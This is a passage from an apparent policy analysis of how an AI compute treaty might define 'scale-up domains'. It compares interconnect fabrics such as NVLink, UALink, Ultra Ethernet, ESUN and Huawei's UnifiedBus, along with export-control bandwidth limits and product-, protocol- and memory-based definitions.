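The best public evidence of how slower NVLink affected a developer comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, the main training run took less than two months and 2.66 million GPU-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek designed the model and its software around these chips. It trained with pipeline and expert parallelism and avoided tensor parallelism, a choice its engineers later attributed to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Each group of experts occupied eight servers, so many tokens had to cross InfiniBand. To limit this traffic, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs inside. The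 engineers also scheduled the work so that GPUs could calculate while data was moving. Managing this traffic took 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

A rough comparison suggests that the total loss was not large. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed NVLink and used about 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11.6 times as many as DeepSeek. Llama also required about 11.5 times as much arithmetic, estimated by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3). The two developers therefore spent almost the same GPU time per unit of arithmetic. DeepSeek should have been faster, though, because it did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, which these chips can do up to twice as fast as the 16-bit multiplication Meta used. Slower links may account for some of the shortfall, but so may the mixture-of-experts design,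 which is harder to run efficiently.

Isolating the effect of the reduced NVLink bandwidth would require the same training run on H100s. Much of DeepSeek's adaptation would have been worthwhile on H100s too, because its expert traffic had to pass through InfiniBand at 50 GB/s per GPU, and the 2022 rule did not slow that network. The 20 processing units handled traffic on both networks, so they don't measure the effect of the NVLink cut either.

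DeepSeek is also only one developer, with unusually good engineers and a model that suited the hardware. A team that needed tensor parallelism for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would probably have lost more from the bandwidth cut. The cut was also mild compared with an interconnect limit. The H800 kept 44% of the H100's NVLink bandwidth and all of its network bandwidth, whereas the switch that Scher and Thiergart propose would leave a pod with a tiny fraction of its normal outside connection. DeepSeek's run is good evidence that halving scale-up bandwidth does not stop a capable developer, but it is weak evidence about a limit hundreds of times stricter.

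### Interconnect tests still in use

The older rule, 4A003.g, outlasted the newer one. It remained in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), which implements the Wassenaar list in the EU. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), that year's revision changed the item only by moving the definitions of the two exempt kinds of controller into its note. The EU updated the list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from an export-software company, describes additions for integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment but mentions no change to computer interconnects, so the 2 GB/s test almost certainly remains in force.

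US controls have also included less restrictive tiers, which mainly affect exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a 150 GB/s test for chips to one of these tiers in 2022 and kept that entry in its 2023 revision. Older tests in the same tiers have much lower limits.

| Item | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3A991.a.3 | A port that directly connects parallel microprocessors | 2.5 MB/s |
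| 4A994.j | External connections between computers | 80 MB/s |
| 4A003.g | Each external link between computers, one way | 2 GB/s |
| 3A991.p.2 | All of a chip's inputs and outputs, both directions | 150 GB/s |
| 3A090.a, from 2022 to 2023 | The same total, combined with a processing score | 600 GB/s |

An ordinary gigabit Ethernet port, at 125 MB/s, exceeds the first two limits, but the 2.5 MB/s test appeared again in a 2025 Council of the European Union document for a sanctions annex. An outdated limit does little harm in a list meant to cover nearly all modern electronics, but it would outlaw ordinary equipment if used in a treaty that banned large linked groups.

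Interconnect bandwidth has also returned to US controls on AI chips. After the 2023 revision, NVIDIA designed the H20 for China with a much slower processor than the H100 but the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had notified the company directly instead of publishing a general rule.

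## NVLink Fusion and definitions by product

The H20 licence requirement uses one named product as a benchmark for others. A treaty could similarly define a scale-up domain as any group of accelerators joined by NVLink or by another fabric on an agreed list. This is the simplest definition, and it works well for NVIDIA's own racks. An inspector who opens a GB300 NVL72 can recognise the NVLink switch trays and count the GPUs attached to them without asking what the GPUs are computing.

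Until 2025, a rack that used NVLink was certain to have NVIDIA accelerators. That changed in May 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own chips to NVLink.

### What NVIDIA supplies

The main component is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that a company packages with its own accelerator. The chiplet handles the NVLink connection, so the company does not have to build that connection itself. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*, NVIDIA provides only the finished chiplet and does not license NVLink for others to implement.

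Fusion also includes NVLink-C2C, which NVIDIA does license. This short-range link joins a processor to an accelerator beside it. Because it shares a name with the fabric that connects a whole rack, a treaty that counted every chip "joined by NVLink" would count host processors as well as accelerators.

Partners can also buy the sixth-generation switch trays that NVIDIA uses in its Vera Rubin racks. These can connect up to 72 custom accelerators, with 1,800 GB/s per accelerator in each direction. NVIDIA also offers a rack design called MGX, which covers the trays, power and cooling. In August 2026, it added a type of high-bandwidth memory to the platform. Companies can take "as little or much of the platform as they want", so two Fusion systems may have little in common apart from NVLink.

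### Which chips can be combined

When NVLink Fusion launched, a partner could connect its own CPUs to NVIDIA GPUs, or its own accelerators to NVIDIA CPUs, but could not replace both. ServeTheHome judged that this restriction came from licensing rather than the technology.

NVIDIA seems to have relaxed the restriction since, at least for its largest partner. In December 2025, Amazon said it was designing its next accelerator, Trainium4, to support NVLink Fusion and to work with its Graviton CPUs in MGX racks. Such a rack could contain no NVIDIA CPUs or GPUs, although it would still need NVIDIA's chiplets and switches.

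It is less clear whether NVIDIA GPUs and another company's accelerators can share one NVLink domain. NVIDIA promotes Fusion for data centres that use both in the same type of rack, but mostly describes the two as separate systems that divide the work. Xu and colleagues call a mixed domain a "heterogeneous domain", whose members can differ in vendor, generation and memory. A rule that counted only NVIDIA's chips would understate the size of such a domain.

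### Who has signed up

The first partners were mostly companies that help others design chips, including MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip. Fujitsu and Qualcomm planned CPUs. By September 2026, NVIDIA listed 16 partners, among them Amazon, Intel, Arm and Samsung, but not Qualcomm. *Nvidia and MediaTek build AI edge-to-cloud platforms* (Gibson, 2026) reports that MediaTek expanded its role that month and will use Fusion in a platform for cloud companies and AI developers. NVIDIA also invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*.

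Far fewer companies have named an accelerator that will use NVLink. Besides Amazon, the start-up d-Matrix plans to use it to connect its Raptor inference chips. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the Korean company Rebellions would do the same with its R200, and that SK Telecom planned to deploy the systems.

All three Fusion accelerators were still plans in early December 2026. Amazon aims to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). A treaty signed now would have to deal with these accelerators within a year or two.

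### The same chip on two fabrics

Trainium4 is hard to classify with a product list because Amazon may build it in two versions. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reported that one version would use NVLink and the other UALink, an open standard that several of NVIDIA's competitors support. Amazon has confirmed only the NVLink plan.

Suppose a treaty allows at most 72 accelerators in a domain and its list of qualifying interconnects includes only NVLink. Seventy-two Trainium4 chips on NVLink switches would be exactly at the limit. If Amazon connected a second rack, which Patel and colleagues expect to be possible, the domain would grow to 144 chips and break the rule. The same 144 chips on UALink switches would be legal because they would not count as a domain under this definition, even though they would have the same processors and memory and probably a similar ability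 to train a model.

Adding UALink to the list would solve this problem, but Amazon's current chip shows that it would not be enough. Trainium3 has been on sale since December 2025, and its fabric has the brand name NeuronLink. Patel and colleagues report that NeuronLink's switches use PCI Express at first and will later move to UALink. A treaty could hardly list PCI Express, which is in nearly every server, but leaving it out would miss a domain larger and faster than NVIDIA's GB300 rack.

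| System | Fabric | Accelerators in one domain | One-way bandwidth per accelerator | Covered if the list names only NVLink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (2016) | NVLink | 8 | 80 GB/s | Yes |
| GB300 NVL72 | NVLink | 72 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| Trainium3, largest version | NeuronLink over PCI Express | 144 | 1,200 GB/s | No |
| Custom accelerators with Fusion | NVLink | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | Yes |

The treaty could list "NeuronLink" by name. Amazon would then control what the entry meant, and could escape it by choosing a new brand.

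It is hard to tell from the NVLink Fusion brand which fabric Amazon's Trainium4 will use. Amazon's latest figures, given at its conference in December 2026, describe a domain of up to 1,152 chips with twice Trainium3's NeuronLink bandwidth, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The domain size matches the maximum in NVIDIA's plans for Fusion, which might suggest NVLink, but the bandwidth points to another fabric, because it would be about 2,400 GB/s, a third more than NVIDIA offers on its current switches. An inspector would need technical documents to settle the question.

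Listing complete systems instead of fabrics would give each entry a definite number of chips, but the list would be long. Trainium3 comes in four rack configurations, with domains of 16, 64, 64 and 144 chips. Product names can also mislead about size. Patel and colleagues called NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack the NVL144, a name based on counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU package separately. NVIDIA now sells the rack as the NVL72.

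### What "NVLink-class" could mean

Drafters might try to avoid these problems by writing "NVLink-class" in the treaty to cover equivalent fabrics without naming them, but they would still have to decide what a fabric must have in common with NVLink to qualify.

Defining "NVLink-class" by speed requires choosing a generation, because NVLink has become more than 20 times faster since 2016. If the 2016 version sets the standard, an ordinary 800 Gbit/s network card qualifies, and the scale-out network becomes part of the domain. If the 2026 version sets it, NVIDIA's own GB300 rack is too slow to qualify. A treaty could name one generation, such as the 900 GB/s of the GB300, but the product name would then just stand for a speed limit. The treaty would also have to specify how to measure speed, since NVIDIA has given both 3.6 TB/s and 3 TB/s for the sixth generation.

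A scale-up domain could also be defined by what its fabric can do. NVIDIA's switches let each accelerator read and write the others' memory directly, and they can add up values from many accelerators as the data passes through. UALink also provides direct memory access, so a definition based on that feature would be broader than a list of products. It would define the domain by shared memory, with NVLink as the best-known example.

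Domain size cannot serve as the standard, because NVLink domains already range from eight GPUs to 72, with 576 announced.

The H20 requirement avoids this vagueness by specifying which of the chip's properties count. "NVLink-class" could work as a legal term if the treaty also specified which properties count. Those properties would then define the domain, and the name would only indicate roughly where the threshold lies.

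### Keeping the list up to date

One reply is that lists can be updated, and for the largest American vendors this is fairly convincing. Governments already revise export control lists regularly, and new accelerators rarely come as a surprise. Amazon announced Trainium4 at least 19 months before its planned launch, so even a yearly review could have added its fabric in time.

A complete list would still be hard to write. Xu and colleagues examined eleven families of scale-up fabric in their November 2026 survey:

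- NVIDIA's NVLink
- AMD's Infinity Fabric
- Google's Inter-Chip Interconnect
- ICN from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company
- Huawei's UnifiedBus
- Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet
- UALink
- Tesla's TTP
- ByteDance's EthLink
- ESUN, an Ethernet project run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs
- High-Throughput Ethernet, or ETH+

They describe these eleven as representative, but the list omits NeuronLink, which Amazon was already selling when they surveyed the field in late 2026. Specialists could reasonably leave it out of a survey, but a treaty list without it would exempt every Trainium cluster.

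The eleven also differ in kind, since some are complete systems from one vendor and others specify only part of a fabric. For example, ESUN covers the lower layers of the network, and Broadcom's project includes a transport protocol that can run on top of it. The two are complementary, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multiple AI Scale-Up Options Emerge*, so a single machine could match two entries on the list. If a machine combined only one of them with something unlisted, people could dispute whether it matched the list.

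New protocols also appear quickly. UALink and ESUN both arrived in 2025, and within months UALink had a second version that runs on PCI Express signalling. The start-up Upscale AI is developing switch hardware meant to handle any of the competing protocols. If it succeeds, a switch's model number will no longer be enough to tell which fabric it is part of.

Politics could delay updates to the list more than technology does. At least three of the eleven families come from Chinese companies, and several of the others from American ones. Each government would have a reason to keep its own companies' fabrics off the list. Every addition would also immediately turn some existing clusters into regulated domains, and their owners would ask for exemptions or time to rebuild.

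A treaty could instead list the fabrics permitted in large clusters and treat all others as scale-up until a technical body approves them. New fabrics would then be covered from the first day, and vendors would have an incentive to submit documents early. But harmless network products would also have to wait for approval, and the technical body would still need some other definition to decide which ones to approve.

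### The four tests

A product list does badly on coverage. It includes a 2016 server whose links are slower than a modern network card, and it can miss 144 accelerators with faster links than a GB300. Adding entries would help only with fabrics that the drafters know about and can name without also including much of the other equipment in a data centre.

The list's main strength is that inspectors can check it, but Fusion makes this harder. The chiplet is sealed inside another company's chip package, where an inspector cannot see it. The rack's appearance will also reveal less, because NVIDIA has contributed its Vera Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). NVIDIA advertises that owners can easily switch capacity between GPUs and other accelerators, so the results of one visit may soon be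 out of date. The switch trays remain good evidence, since the accelerators need them to form a large domain and inspectors can identify them. NVIDIA's sales records would be a second check as long as it controls the supply of chiplets and switches.

A list that named only NVLink would be harder for some operators to evade than for others. An operator with NVIDIA GPUs has no good alternative, because NVLink is built into the chip, and PCI Express and network cards are several times slower. Amazon would lose very little if it really does build both versions of Trainium4, because it would already have paid to develop the one without NVLink. Performance would probably not suffer much either. Semiconductor Engineering puts the delay on UALink below 500 nanoseconds, and Patel and colleagues expect Amazon to choose UALink for the best-performing version of Trainium3. The list would therefore mostly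 restrict NVIDIA's customers and give everyone else a reason to buy from NVIDIA's competitors.

Without updates, a list would probably fail the fourth test within one hardware generation, or about two years. It could still be useful as an annex to a broader definition. Products on the list would automatically count as scale-up fabrics, so inspectors would not have to measure every NVL72. They would apply the broader definition to anything not listed. MIRI's draft agreement uses product names similarly, as examples of a definition that does not depend on them.

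## UALink, Ultra Ethernet and definitions by protocol

A broader definition could classify networks by protocol, the rules that devices follow to format, address and deliver data. The simplest version would count Ethernet and InfiniBand as scale-out networks and any other protocol between accelerators as scale-up. Drafters would not need to maintain a list of fabrics, because the rule would cover a new special-purpose protocol as soon as it appeared.

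This rule works well for current NVIDIA and Amazon systems. It limits a GB300 NVL72's domain to 72 GPUs and covers all 144 chips in Amazon's largest Trainium3 system. But it would sometimes cover too much. For example, Omni-Path, a supercomputer network with its own protocol, can join thousands of ordinary servers, which would all count as one domain under the rule. Drafters could exempt Omni-Path by name, since its links are slow by scale-up standards.

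Ethernet is a bigger problem because several companies now use it inside scale-up domains, including AMD in the first racks of its Helios system. If the rule were applied literally, each of the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack would be a separate domain.

### The layers of a protocol

Engineers describe a network as a stack of layers, each of which does one part of the job:

- The physical layer turns bits into electrical or optical signals.
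- The link layer groups bits into frames and gets them across one cable to the next device.
- The network layer supplies addresses and finds a route through the switches.
- The transport layer makes sure that data reaches the far end, and slows the sender down when the network is congested.
- The transaction layer, which most scale-up protocols have, turns a request to read or write another accelerator's memory into packets.

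Strictly speaking, Ethernet covers only the two lowest layers of the network stack. RoCE and ordinary office traffic both run on it, with different protocols on top. If a treaty exempted "Ethernet", a vendor could therefore run a scale-up protocol over Ethernet and still qualify for the exemption.

### Four standards, layer by layer

UALink is the main open alternative to NVLink. Its consortium published version 1.0 in April 2025. The physical layer is adapted from 200-gigabit Ethernet, which lets chip designers reuse proven circuits, but the layers above it are specific to UALink. The link layer sends data in fixed units of 640 bytes. Each accelerator has a 10-bit identifier instead of an Ethernet or IP address, which limits a domain to 1,024 accelerators. The specification also forbids links between switches. At the top of the stack, accelerators read and write each other's memory.

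Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. According to Xu and colleagues, the consortium now describes the upper layers in a common specification and the lower two layers in separate documents with their own version numbers. The same upper layers can run on signalling adapted from Ethernet or from PCI Express. Because "UALink" now refers to the upper layers of a stack and "Ethernet" to the lower ones, a single machine can use both.

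The new version also lets switches carry out collective operations. An accelerator can tell the switch which data to add up, and the switch reads the values from each accelerator's memory, sums them and writes the result back. This feature is optional, and it would not help distinguish scale-up from scale-out, because NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can also sum data in transit.

Ultra Ethernet comes from a different consortium, which AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and others announced in 2023. It is mainly a new transport layer for scale-out networks. RoCE uses InfiniBand's transport, which needs packets to arrive in order and without losses. To prevent losses, an Ethernet switch has to pause its neighbours when its buffers fill up, which can spread the congestion. Ultra Ethernet tolerates lost and reordered packets. The sender varies a number in each packet's header, and switches use that number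 to choose between equally good routes, so the packets of one message spread across the network.

Ultra Ethernet's designers kept its lower layers compatible with existing equipment. Version 1.0 uses ordinary internet addresses and requires only two common features from a switch, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). The designers wrote version 1.0 mainly for the "backend" network, which has links of 10 to 150 metres, fairly large messages and up to millions of endpoints. The paper distinguishes this from the "local" or scale-up network, which has a range of up to 10 metres and aims for delays below a microsecond.

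So far this supports a definition by protocol, since the designers had one kind of network in mind. But Hoefler and colleagues say that version 1.0 can run on local networks and that later versions may target them more directly. They name Ethernet and NVLink as technologies already used in local networks.

The Open Compute Project has two standards for Ethernet inside a scale-up domain. ESUN, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, covers the lower layers and replaces the long internet headers with a short one. SUE-T, which grew out of Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), followed in October 2026 and covers transport and memory requests.

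SUE-T is difficult to classify because it reuses transport functions and message formats from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, whose focus is scale-out networks, yet one accelerator could use it to write to another's memory in the same rack. It can run over ESUN or over ordinary internet packets on ordinary Ethernet, in which case it uses the same addresses and frames as any data centre network. SUE-T works best with a single level of switches. Its addressing allows for about 16,000 accelerators, but nobody has yet demonstrated a network of that size.

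| Standard | Physical and link layers | Network and transport layers | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCEv2 | Ethernet | Internet addresses, InfiniBand's transport | Scale-out |
| Ultra Ethernet 1.0 | Ethernet, with optional additions | Internet addresses, new transport | Mainly scale-out |
| UALink | Signalling from Ethernet or PCI Express, own link layer | Own 10-bit addresses | Scale-up |
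| ESUN | Ethernet | Short header of its own, no transport | Scale-up |
| SUE-T | Supplied by the network below | Transport from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Scale-up |

### Ethernet inside scale-up domains

Ethernet was already used for scale-up before these standards existed. Intel's Gaudi 3, introduced in 2024, has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gbit/s on each accelerator. In an eight-accelerator server, 21 of the ports connect each accelerator to its seven neighbours, with three links to each, and the other three lead out of the server. Each accelerator therefore has 525 GB/s in each direction inside the server and 75 GB/s outside it. An engineer would see a clear edge at eight accelerators, where bandwidth falls by a factor of seven, but the protocol doesn't change there because all 24 ports use RoCE.

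Helios does this at the scale of a rack. In *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, Shilov (2026) reported that the first systems carry UALink over Ethernet rather than using native UALink. The sending GPU creates a UALink memory request and wraps it in an Ethernet frame. An Ethernet switch forwards the frame without having to interpret the request, and the receiving GPU unwraps it. AMD specifies the rack with 72 GPUs and a total scale-up bandwidth of 260 TB/s, counting both directions. That is about 1,800 GB/s per GPU in each direction, the same as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72.

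Helios carries UALink requests inside Ethernet frames. The treaty's rule exempts Ethernet but not UALink, so Helios has a scale-up domain of one GPU if the rule refers to the outer frame, and of 72 if it refers to the request inside.

| System | Protocol inside the domain | Accelerators in the domain | Size under a rule that exempts Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | NVLink | 72 | 72 |
| Trainium3, largest version | NeuronLink over PCI Express | 144 | 144 |
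| Native UALink | UALink | Up to 1,024 | Up to 1,024 |
| Helios, first systems | UALink over Ethernet | 72 | 1 |
| Gaudi 3 server | RoCE over Ethernet | 8 | 1 |

Drafters could fix the Helios case by counting UALink as scale-up whatever network carries it, and they could add SUE-T in the same way. The definition would again rely on a list, now of protocols instead of products, and it would still miss Gaudi 3, which uses RoCE for scale-up. RoCE cannot go on the list because most Ethernet-based AI clusters use it for scale-out.

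Systems like Helios will probably become more common. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 4 December 2026) reports that the chip company Marvell has stopped developing switches for native UALink. Its chief executive explained the decision with an industry saying, "Ethernet always wins". Marvell will concentrate on UALink over Ethernet, ESUN and other Ethernet-based designs.

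Earlier in 2026, Marvell executive Dave Lazovsky described UALink's memory reads and writes as inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets, according to *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* (张, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. Marvell still chose Ethernet. A company can prefer Ethernet because it has more suppliers, customers and engineers who know how to run it. These advantages have little to do with whether a group of chips forms a scale-up domain, but they will influence which protocol the group uses.

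Other suppliers could still make native UALink switches, so the decision does not end the protocol. But it gives treaty drafters less reason to assume that companies will use native UALink, including Amazon, which reportedly planned to move NeuronLink onto UALink switches.

Network companies have also started to design scale-up and scale-out networks together. In October 2026, Arista, which makes Ethernet switches, published reference designs with partners including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft to help customers build both kinds of network with Ethernet, as Cooney (2026) reported in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric*. Upscale AI plans to go further with multi-protocol switches.

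### One switch chip in both roles

An Ethernet switch chip can serve in either a scale-up or a scale-out network, and Broadcom sells its Tomahawk 6 for both. The chip has a capacity of 102.4 Tbit/s, enough for 512 ports of 200 Gbit/s. Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in December 2025 that its scale-up switch for Helios would use it.

The chip's role depends on its wiring. For scale-up, an operator could connect 512 accelerators to each of 36 such chips, with one 200 Gbit/s link between every accelerator and every chip. Each accelerator would then have 900 GB/s one way, as in a GB300 NVL72, and could reach any other through a single switch.

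For scale-out, the operator would arrange the same chips in two tiers. Each leaf switch would use 256 ports for accelerators and 256 for links to spine switches. With 512 leaves and 256 spines, the network would reach 131,072 accelerators, each with only one 25 GB/s link. Nobody would call this network a scale-up domain, although it uses the same chips and protocol as the first design, which has a domain of 512 accelerators.

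Vendors also make chips designed mainly for one role. A conventional switch reads a packet's header, looks up its destination, stores the packet in a buffer and schedules it for sending, and each step adds delay. Xu and colleagues write that a scale-up switch should start forwarding a packet before all of it has arrived, and should keep its buffers small because data that waits in a deep buffer arrives late. A scale-out switch benefits more from large routing tables and from buffers that can absorb bursts of traffic from many machines.

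Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra is closer to the scale-up design. It has half the capacity of Tomahawk 6, but Broadcom gives its delay as 250 nanoseconds, and it can add up data for collective operations. However, Broadcom also sells it for supercomputers, which join many separate servers. Most of the differences are of degree. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) highlights another switch chip's number of ports, short delay and high bandwidth, all of which are useful in both networks.

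An inspector who finds an NVLink switch or a native UALink switch has good evidence of a scale-up domain, because neither can take the place of an ordinary Ethernet switch. An Ethernet switch could be used for scale-up or scale-out, and the inspector can't tell which without knowing how many links run to each accelerator.

### The case for a technical difference

Many network engineers would object that this makes the two kinds of protocol sound more alike than they are. Xu and colleagues call UALink's 200-gigabit version "IEEE 802.3-derived", after the Ethernet standard, and avoid the term "Ethernet-compatible". Two protocols can share a physical layer and still be unable to communicate. If someone connected a native UALink port to an Ethernet switch, the signal speeds might match, but the switch would receive 640-byte units without the Ethernet header it needs to forward them.

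This distinction could improve the treaty's wording, which could classify a protocol by whether an ordinary Ethernet switch could forward its packets rather than by whether a vendor calls it Ethernet. Native UALink would fail this test and count as scale-up. ByteDance's EthLink probably would too, because it replaces the standard 14-byte Ethernet header with a six-byte one. Ultra Ethernet would pass. UALink over Ethernet would also pass, because it is wrapped precisely so that Ethernet switches can forward it, so the better wording would still exempt Helios.

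The objection also applies to how protocols handle errors and congestion. Most scale-up protocols use link-level retransmission, in which each device keeps a copy of what it sends until its neighbour confirms that the data arrived intact. If a frame is corrupted, the device resends it over that one hop only. In RoCE, the original sender normally has to resend the data across the whole route, so the accelerators wait longer.

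Most also use credit-based flow control. The receiver signals how much buffer space it has as credit. Its neighbour uses up this credit as it sends data, and stops before the buffer can overflow. In RoCE networks, the receiver usually sends a pause signal when its buffer is nearly full. Credits waste less buffer space and are less likely to hold up unrelated traffic behind one blocked packet.

Xu and colleagues conclude from these and other differences that scale-up protocols are "not merely faster versions of conventional scale-out stacks". They are right about the engineering. A network for one rack can have short addresses, central management and hardly any congestion control, because its designers know how many accelerators it will connect and how far apart they are.

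None of these features is exclusive to scale-up networks. InfiniBand has always used credit-based flow control, so defining a scale-up domain by credits would make Microsoft's 4,608-GPU InfiniBand cluster a single domain. Ultra Ethernet offers both credits and link-level retransmission as optional extensions. Conversely, Tesla's TTPoE, one of the eleven scale-up families that Xu and colleagues examined, runs over standard Ethernet components and handles flow control and retransmission end to end, as a scale-out protocol would.

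The differences between scale-up and scale-out protocols also shrink as domains grow. With a single level of switches, congestion stays local and the transport layer can be very simple. According to SUE-T's specification, congestion control is unnecessary in such a network but necessary in one with three levels. More levels create more routes, more places where traffic can collide and more failures to work around. Scale-up protocols will therefore need more of the mechanisms of scale-out protocols as their domains spread over several racks, and those larger domains would matter most for a treaty.

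### A 256-byte transfer

Shorter headers are the easiest of these differences to measure. Xu and colleagues compared how many bytes different protocols send to deliver 256 bytes of useful data. The encoding efficiency is 256 divided by that total.

With RoCEv2 and the older type of internet address (IPv4), the headers and checks come to 78 bytes:

- 14 for the Ethernet header;
- 20 for the internet header;
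- 8 for UDP, a simple protocol that identifies the type of traffic;
- 28 for the remote memory operation;
- 8 for two error checks.

The total is 334 bytes, so the efficiency is 256/334, or 76.6%. ESUN uses the same 14-byte Ethernet header but adds only a 4-byte header of its own and a 4-byte check, for a total of 278 bytes and an efficiency of 92.1%.

| Protocol | Bytes sent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
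| ESUN alone | At least 278 | At most 92.1% |
| SUE-T over ESUN | At least 302 | At most 84.8% |
| RoCEv2 with IPv4 | 334 | 76.6% |
| RoCEv2 with IPv6 | 354 | 72.3% |
| Ultra Ethernet | At least 360 | At most 71.1% |
| UALink, isolated message | 640 | 40.0% |

The comparison between ESUN and RoCEv2 favors ESUN, which has no transport layer or memory requests. Something else has to supply these, and ESUN's total leaves out the headers they need. SUE-T over ESUN is closer to RoCEv2 in function, and its advantage is about eight percentage points instead of fifteen. The eight-point figure is an upper limit because it leaves out optional headers. The RoCEv2 figures are exact for the parts they include, but all the figures omit gaps between packets, retransmissions and most physical-layer overhead.

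UALink's 40% is the most misleading number because it applies to a single 256-byte message in a 640-byte unit, with control data and padding filling the rest. A busy link would pack several messages together, and if two fitted into one unit, the efficiency would double to 80%. If a treaty defined scale-up by header efficiency and tested it on a single message, UALink would do worst and count as scale-out, even though it is the protocol designed most purely for scale-up.

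The result also depends heavily on packet size. With 4,096 bytes of data and the same headers, RoCEv2 would reach 98.1% and SUE-T over ESUN 98.9%, so the difference almost disappears. Training mostly uses large transfers, such as the 50 MB all-reduces in the small example from Avesani and colleagues. In inference with Llama 3.1 405B, the data for one token in one layer is still about 33 KB. Short headers matter most when accelerators read or write small pieces of each other's memory.

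Link speed can easily outweigh protocol overhead. A fabric that offered 1,800 GB/s per accelerator and carried only 256-byte RoCEv2 transfers would still deliver about 1,380 GB/s of useful data, about 50% more than the full NVLink bandwidth of a GB300 GPU.

A vendor could also escape a limit on header length by padding its packets. Adding 40 bytes to each SUE-T packet would make its overhead longer than RoCEv2's. This would reduce useful bandwidth by about 12% for 256-byte transfers, but only about 1% for 4,096-byte ones.

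### Which protocols could count automatically

A rule that excludes all Ethernet from scale-up misses Helios and Gaudi 3. Counting all Ethernet as scale-up would be worse, because whole data centres would count as single domains. Checking the protocols above Ethernet helps identify the Helios domain, but not Gaudi 3's, because Gaudi 3 uses the same protocols at every layer inside and outside its domain.

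Inspection is easy only for special-purpose hardware. To find out what an Ethernet switch carries, an inspector could capture packets and read their headers. Ultra Ethernet traffic over UDP, for example, has its own port number, 4793, and its optional encryption hides the data and the requested operation but not the network address. An inspector could therefore identify the protocol without seeing the operator's data. But a capture covers only one moment, and the operator may be able to change the software afterwards. Inspectors would also need access to links inside the rack, and they might learn little about hundreds of links from a sample of one.

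How hard the rule is to avoid depends on the supplier, as it does with a product list. NVIDIA's customers would still be tied to NVLink, while AMD's would not have to do anything, because Helios already uses Ethernet. Shilov warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could reduce the performance of Helios, and an operator might lose some speed compared with native UALink. That loss is unlikely to deter anyone, since AMD and Marvell have both accepted it without having a treaty to avoid.

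The rule would also soon become outdated. When UALink 1.0 came out in April 2025, a treaty could reasonably have classed UALink and Ethernet as mutually exclusive. Within 20 months, AMD and Marvell had both chosen to run UALink over Ethernet.

A treaty could still use protocol to identify some scale-up domains, but not to rule them out. Accelerators joined by NVLink, native UALink or another special-purpose protocol would automatically count as a scale-up domain, with exemptions for slow networks such as Omni-Path. Accelerators joined by Ethernet or InfiniBand would need a second test, based on something like bandwidth per accelerator or access to shared memory. Inspectors could then classify an NVL72 quickly and spend their time on systems like Helios. If more vendors follow AMD and Marvell, inspectors will need the second test in most cases.

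## Huawei's UnifiedBus and definitions by shared memory or addressing

For systems like Helios, drafters could define a domain by what software on the chips can do rather than by protocol. One such rule would group accelerators that can read and write each other's memory directly. Another would group those that share one scheme of addresses, routing and management. Both rules are hard to apply to UnifiedBus, because Huawei designed it to connect processors, memory and accelerators at every scale.

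The memory rule classifies Helios correctly, because the rack's 72 GPUs read and write each other's memory and so count as one domain. The word "directly" is harder to apply, because software can reach another chip's memory in several ways.

### Four ways to fetch 64 bytes

Suppose a program on accelerator A needs 64 bytes from the memory of accelerator B, which is in another server.

The program could use a load, the same kind of instruction it uses to read its own memory, with an address that belongs to B. A's hardware turns the instruction into a request and sends it over the fabric. B's hardware reads the 64 bytes without involving any program on B and returns them to one of A's registers, the small slots that hold the values a processor is working on. Any instruction that needs the value waits until it arrives. A store writes a value from A to B's memory, and A can usually carry on before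 programs on B see the new value.

A get copies the data into A's memory instead of a register. The program calls a function in a communication library, such as NVIDIA's NVSHMEM, and specifies the chip, the location and the number of bytes. It can compute something else during the copy, but has to confirm that the copy has finished before using the data. A put copies data from A to B.

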